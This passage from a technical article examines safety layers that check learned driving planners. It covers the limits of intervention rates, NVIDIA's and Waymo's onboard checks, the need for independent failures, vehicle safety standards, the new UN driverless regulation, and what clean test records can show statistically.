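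Unfamiliar traffic is harder to handle because it can affect both the safety layer and the policy at once. The layer's forecasts may be wrong, and the policy may have little experience of near-crashes because the layer prevented them during training. Krasowski and colleagues note that policies trained without a layer can sometimes learn more about their environment by trying unsafe actions. Some simulated episodes with the layer off could give a driving policy that experience. The policy and the layer are also more likely to fail together if they learn from the same data. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026), for example, both the policy and the filter depend on one learned model of the system.

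### What the intervention rate leaves out

The intervention rate is the share of steps in which the layer changes the proposed action, and it is easy to record. A falling rate during training usually means the policy is learning to propose acceptable actions, as Tearle and colleagues' racing network did by imitation. If the rate rises suddenly on the road, traffic may have changed or a sensor may be faulty.

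The intervention rate measures how often the safety layer corrects the policy, not how serious the corrections are. Two policies may both be corrected in 1% of steps, even if one needs only tiny steering changes and the other tries to merge into a lorry. The rate can also be low because the policy hardly moves or because the layer misses dangers. For example, if the merging shield allows a merge that leaves too little room to brake, no intervention is counted for that step. Penalizing corrections can make this worse, because it rewards the policy for finding actions that the layer accepts, including those it accepts by mistake.

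Intervention rates from different methods may not be comparable. For replacement and projection, Krasowski and colleagues count changed actions. For masking, where the policy can only choose permitted actions, they measure the size of the permitted set relative to its size at the system's resting point. Their finding that replacement intervenes less than masking is therefore based on two different quantities.

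A more informative test is to record the size of each correction and the traffic situation in which it occurred, then replay those situations in a simulator with the safety layer off to see which of the refused actions would have led to a crash.

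## Safety layers in production vehicles and what a safety case must add

NVIDIA and Waymo have both put learned planners on public roads, and both say that a separate component in the car checks the planner's proposals. They publish much less about these checks than research groups publish about theirs, so outsiders can compare their general layout with that of a shield or a predictive safety filter, but not their assumptions or failure rates.

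### NVIDIA's two stacks

NVIDIA supplies the driving software for the Mercedes-Benz CLA under the name DRIVE AV. An end-to-end network does the core driving, while a "classical" stack, divided into the usual layers, runs alongside it as a safety check.

NVIDIA has given three descriptions of how the classical stack can overrule the network. A block diagram from May 2025 (NVIDIA, 2025) shows safety guardrails that send the control layer either a "Validated E2E Plan" or a "Fallback Plan". In January 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, spoke of a "policy and safety evaluator", according to the transcript in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026). If the evaluator's confidence in the situation is high enough, the network (called Alpamayo) drives, and otherwise control returns to the classical stack. Later that year Xinzhou Wu, who runs the automotive division, told The Verge in *Even Nvidia’s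 head of automotive fights with Nvidia for compute* (2026) that the classical stack verifies every trajectory from the network, at every frame, in the car.

All three could describe the same mechanism, but a confidence test and a trajectory test catch different errors. A confidence test can trigger a handover in a strange situation before the network proposes anything dangerous, but it doesn't help when the network is confident and wrong, as with the five networks that all learned braking on dry roads. A trajectory test can catch that error if the checker's information about the road is correct.

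The diagram shows a choice between two complete plans, so the design looks more like a shield with a planned replacement than a predictive safety filter. NVIDIA does not disclose the exact rule by which one stack overrules the other, how far ahead the check extends, what assumptions it uses about other drivers, or whether anything checks the fallback plan before the car switches to it. MPC does not appear in any of the descriptions.

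In a June 2026 post about its Halos safety software, NVIDIA describes the guardrails as deterministic, rule-based functions. They include automatic emergency braking, which can activate even if the planner has detected no hazard.

Wu also said that a classical stack usually takes several hundred milliseconds to get from sensor data to a trajectory, while NVIDIA keeps the network under 100 milliseconds. If the CLA's classical stack takes 300 milliseconds, a car at 20 metres per second travels six metres in that time. The check would then compare a new trajectory with an older picture of the traffic. Forecasting the motion of known road users can make up for most of the delay, but it can't account for a pedestrian who has just stepped out.

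Huang keeps the classical stack because, with Alpamayo, "we don't know what it can't do". That reason is more convincing than his claim that the CLA is the only car in the world with both kinds of stack. Hawkins (2026), in *Nvidia's head of autonomous driving opens up about his plan*, points out that other developers also combine end-to-end networks with explicit safety rules.

### Waymo's validation layer

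Waymo runs robotaxis without anyone at the wheel. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large model with three main parts. One combines camera, lidar and radar data, and another interprets unusual scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a clear lane. The third, a decoder, uses their output to predict what other road users will do and generate trajectories for the car. The car runs a smaller model trained to reproduce the large one's behaviour, and a separate validation layer checks the trajectories.

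Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) adds that the layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws. If a trajectory would break a limit or risk a collision, the layer acts as a "hard backstop". Waymo does not explain what the car does instead, and it does not mention MPC.

Unlike NVIDIA's rule-based guardrails, this layer is "AI-based" and uses techniques such as reinforcement learning. A learned check may recognise dangers that nobody thought to write a rule for. But the proofs for predictive safety filters would not cover a network's judgement that a trajectory is safe. And a hard limit protects the car only if the layer correctly detects that a trajectory exceeds it.

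Other developers rely more heavily on a single network. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing end-to-end networks, and Hawkins writes that Tesla relies on such networks exclusively. These journalists' descriptions of the planners do not establish whether a simpler check, such as emergency braking, can override the network's output before the vehicle acts on it.

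Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that purely end-to-end systems could not meet the company's safety standard at its scale. His view deserves some weight because Waymo has more driverless experience than almost any other company. But Waymo gave no figures to support the claim, and Axios notes that a higher standard would also favour Waymo over newer rivals.

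### With and without a driver

Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Ola Källenius, the head of Mercedes-Benz, called the CLA's driver-assistance system "a very sophisticated level two system". At Level 2 of the industry's automation scale, the driver must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. At Level 4, the level of Waymo's robotaxis, the system does all the driving within a defined area and set of conditions, and nobody in the car has to be ready to take over.

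Level 2 and Level 4 systems need different backup plans. In its safety report, NVIDIA states that a Level 2 system must detect a failure and return control to the driver, while a Level 4 system must keep operating safely until it reaches a "minimal-risk condition". This condition, for example being stopped on the hard shoulder, serves as the terminal safe set, but the car has to reach it after a failure. The main computer may be the part that failed, so the backup plan must not be stored only there.

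If a Level 2 car rarely crashes, that is partly because drivers braked or steered in time. An NVIDIA executive told Hawkins that drivers had to take over from NVIDIA's system about as often as from Tesla's. But the number of takeovers depends on how cautious the drivers are, and it does not measure how many crashes would have happened without them.

Waymo describes reaching full autonomy by improving a driver-assistance system as a "false summit." Wu sees more continuity between driver assistance and full autonomy, and described the two stacks as the foundation of NVIDIA's Level 4 system, which uses more hardware. The basic version of NVIDIA's sensor platform has 10 cameras, three radars and no lidar, while the Level 4 version has 14 cameras, seven radars and three lidars.

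### Why the two stacks must fail independently

A check helps only in the cases where the planner is wrong, so its average reliability can be misleading. The probability that a dangerous trajectory gets through is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = P(\text{planner fails}) \times P(\text{check fails} \mid \text{planner fails}).$$

Suppose the learned policy and the safety check each fail in one situation in 1,000. If the failures are independent, both fail in one situation in a million. If instead a tenth of each one's failures share a cause, such as low sun that hides a pedestrian from both, they fail together in at least one situation in 10,000, about 100 times as often. Making either component more reliable in other conditions would barely change that rate.

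Besides a camera, two stacks may share a map, clock, power supply or computer, and engineers may train them on recordings that lack the same situations. Separate software removes only some of these common causes of failure.

NVIDIA describes the classical stack in DRIVE AV as a "safety-certified perception and planning stack", so this stack has its own perception software. If the end-to-end network overlooks a pedestrian in a camera image, the classical stack may still detect them. But both stacks appear to use the same sensors, and neither can detect a pedestrian whom every sensor missed.

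Waymo's planner and check may share more. In its 2025 post, Waymo says that structured outputs of the main model, such as objects and road elements, make safety validation in the car possible. The decoder that generates trajectories also produces "signals for trajectory validation". The validation layer therefore seems to take at least some of its inputs from the model it checks. It may also have other inputs, and its software could still be separate. In these posts, neither company reports how often the planner and the check fail together.

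### A pedestrian who is missing from the forecast

Suppose a car is travelling at 14 metres per second (50 km/h) and a pedestrian is standing in its lane 40 metres ahead. The car can brake at 6 m/s², so it needs $14^2/12 \approx 16.3$ metres to stop. The policy proposes holding the speed. A predictive safety filter would normally allow this at first, then apply full braking when the pedestrian is a little over 16 metres away.

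If perception misses a pedestrian on an otherwise empty road, the filter receives an empty list of road users. Every trajectory then satisfies the constraint "keep clear of everyone on the list", so the filter passes the policy's action unchanged at every step and the intervention rate is zero. Because the filter treats the road as empty, it also finds a backup plan for stopping the car at every step, and recursive feasibility holds until the collision.

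The proof is still correct, but it is about a road without a pedestrian. The usual ways of making a filter more cautious do not help here:

- Tightened constraints and calibrated regions add space around a predicted position, and this pedestrian has none.
- Assuming weaker brakes makes the car stop earlier, but only for obstacles on the list.
- The safe distance in Responsibility-Sensitive Safety applies only to road users that the car has detected.
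- Set-based methods can place an imaginary pedestrian behind a parked van, where the sensors cannot see. Here the system classifies the space as visible and empty.

A second stack changes the outcome only if it has information that the first one lacks:

| What happens | Result |
|---|---|
| Both stacks use the same faulty list | Collision at 14 m/s |
| Both detect the pedestrian at 10 m | Collision at about 8.7 m/s (31 km/h) |
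| The checker has its own perception, detects the pedestrian at 25 m and brakes at once | The car stops with 8.7 m to spare |
| As above, but braking starts 0.3 s later | The car stops with 4.5 m to spare |

The two good outcomes require the car to act on the checker's detection when the planner's perception reports nothing. If the car brakes whenever either system reports a pedestrian, it misses only the pedestrians that both overlook, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either one. If each system falsely detects a pedestrian once per 1,000 kilometres, the car makes about two needless emergency stops in that distance, and on a highway such a stop can cause a rear-end collision. Engineers can reduce false alarms by requiring both systems to agree, but then the car can hit someone if either system misses them. Neither NVIDIA nor Waymo explains what its cars do when the two systems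 disagree.

### What the standards require

A safety case is, as the law firm Sidley puts it in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. A proof about a filter can be one piece of evidence in it. Several standards deal with the rest:

| Standard | What it covers | In the pedestrian example |
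|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in electronics and software | A camera fails, and the car must still reach a safe state |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards that arise although nothing is broken | A working camera and network overlook someone in dark clothes |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI components in road vehicles | The training data contained too few pedestrians at night |
| UL 4600 | The safety case for an autonomous vehicle | The developer must argue that the remaining risk is acceptable |

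Under ISO 26262, engineers identify hazards and set a safety goal for each, graded from A to D by how much protection it needs. They then examine how individual parts can fail. The methods NVIDIA lists include dependent failure analysis, a search for single causes that can disable several parts at once. This analysis is directly relevant to whether two stacks are independent.

The testing company TÜV SÜD certified version 6.0 of NVIDIA's operating system to grade D under ISO 26262. This is evidence that the engineers followed a demanding process and that the software handles faults properly, but it does not show that a network running on that system will recognise a pedestrian.

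ISO 21448 covers that problem as "safety of the intended functionality". It concerns risks from the limits of a system that works as designed, and from foreseeable misuse, such as a Level 2 driver who stops watching the road. In NVIDIA's example, perception must fail so seldom that the vehicle rarely misses a pedestrian in its path. The engineer therefore needs measured miss rates for conditions such as darkness and rain, which a proof about the filter cannot provide.

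ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers AI components, including the data used to train and test them and the need to monitor their performance after release. UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers the whole vehicle. It requires the developer to set out claims, arguments and evidence, but does not prescribe a particular design or number of test miles.

For pedestrians, the main claim might be that the car's risk of hitting one is acceptably low where it operates. The developer would have to show that perception reports pedestrians early enough, that the car always plans to stop for those it has reported, that the brakes carry out the plan, and that someone will notice if any of this changes. A predictive safety filter supports the second point, that the car plans to stop. If perception misses a pedestrian in one of every 100,000 encounters that require braking,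 the car will fail at that rate even with a perfect filter and perfect brakes.

### The UN regulation on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the United Nations forum that harmonises vehicle rules, adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The amendments listed by GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, show that it will be UN Regulation No. 185 and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. It does not cover a Level 2 system like the CLA's, because the driver is still responsible for part of the driving.

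The forum also considered a parallel Global Technical Regulation. The proposal, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires virtual, track and road tests, a safety case covering the entire driving task, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan's representative told the forum in March 2026 that the drafts relied more on these elements, and on the company's safety management, than on strict pass-or-fail tests. Auditors must examine manufacturers' safety management, and UN News (2026) adds that simulators and other test environments must meet credibility criteria.

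This approach suits learned planners, since a developer could tune a network to pass any fixed list of tests. It also leaves much to the judgement of the authority that reads the safety case. Sidley notes that the January draft set no single performance threshold, so two authorities could disagree about whether the same evidence is enough.

Adoption does not immediately let driverless cars use the new approval everywhere. The regulation will probably enter into force in early 2027, because new UN Regulations normally go through a six-month period in which countries can object. ERTICO's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* expected this to happen about a month after the vote. Older vehicle rules also need changes to fit automated driving. GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) records a warning that these amendments might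 be late and a proposal to split them between the June and November 2026 sessions.

### What a clean test record can show

A safety case needs numbers for the risks that no proof covers, and a test without a crash gives less reassurance than it seems to. If the probability of a crash is $p$ in each of $n$ independent trials, the probability of seeing none is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

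$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The 3 comes from $\ln 20 \approx 3.0$. After 400 clean simulations, the crash rate could still be as high as 0.75%. For someone who joins a highway twice a day, that would be more than five crashes a year. Li and colleagues' merging system had one crash in 400 runs in its best result at any traffic density, which raises the upper bound to about 1.2%. It takes about three million clean merges to show that fewer than one merge in a million ends in a crash.

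Companies test on a much larger scale. Wu said that NVIDIA runs five million tests a day on about ten versions of its network, or roughly half a million per version if it divides them evenly. If a version passed all half a million, the formula would give a bound of six in a million. But the formula assumes independent trials drawn from the conditions the car will meet. Many of NVIDIA's tests are variations on recorded scenes, for example with a pedestrian who steps out a little later, so a thousand of them may provide much less information than a thousand separate encounters. The bound also applies only to the simulator. If every simulated pedestrian is easy to detect, more tests will not reveal which pedestrians a real camera would miss.

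Waymo reports more than 200 million driverless miles on real roads and tens of billions of simulated miles. 400 simulated merges of 12 seconds each, at 20 metres per second, add up to about 60 miles, so Waymo's cars have driven more than three million times as far on real roads. The two distances are not directly comparable, because every simulated merge episode contained a merge and most road miles are uneventful, but the road miles include situations that nobody thought to simulate.

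Even 200 million miles are too few to put a tight bound on the rate of the rarest events. If a kind of crash had never happened in that distance, the upper bound on its rate would be 1.5 per 100 million miles. Road deaths in the United States run at a little over one per 100 million miles, so even a record without a single death would not show, by this test, that the cars had a lower death rate than average. Waymo also keeps changing its software. If only the current version's miles counted, and it had driven ten million, the bound would rise to 30 per 100 million miles.

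Waymo's record on more common crashes is strong. *ML at Waymo* (Tsui, 2026), a presentation by the company's head of machine-learning platforms, covers more than 170 million miles driven without a human driver up to December 2025. It reports 82% to 92% fewer crashes than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities, in three categories: crashes with an airbag deployment, with an injury, and with a serious injury or worse.

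That result reflects the whole service, including its sensors, maps, planner and choice of where to operate, so outsiders can't tell from it how much the validation layer contributed. The planner might propose dangerous trajectories so rarely that the layer hardly matters, or the layer might prevent a crash every day. To find out, outsiders would need Waymo to publish the trajectories the layer rejected and the results of replaying them without it.
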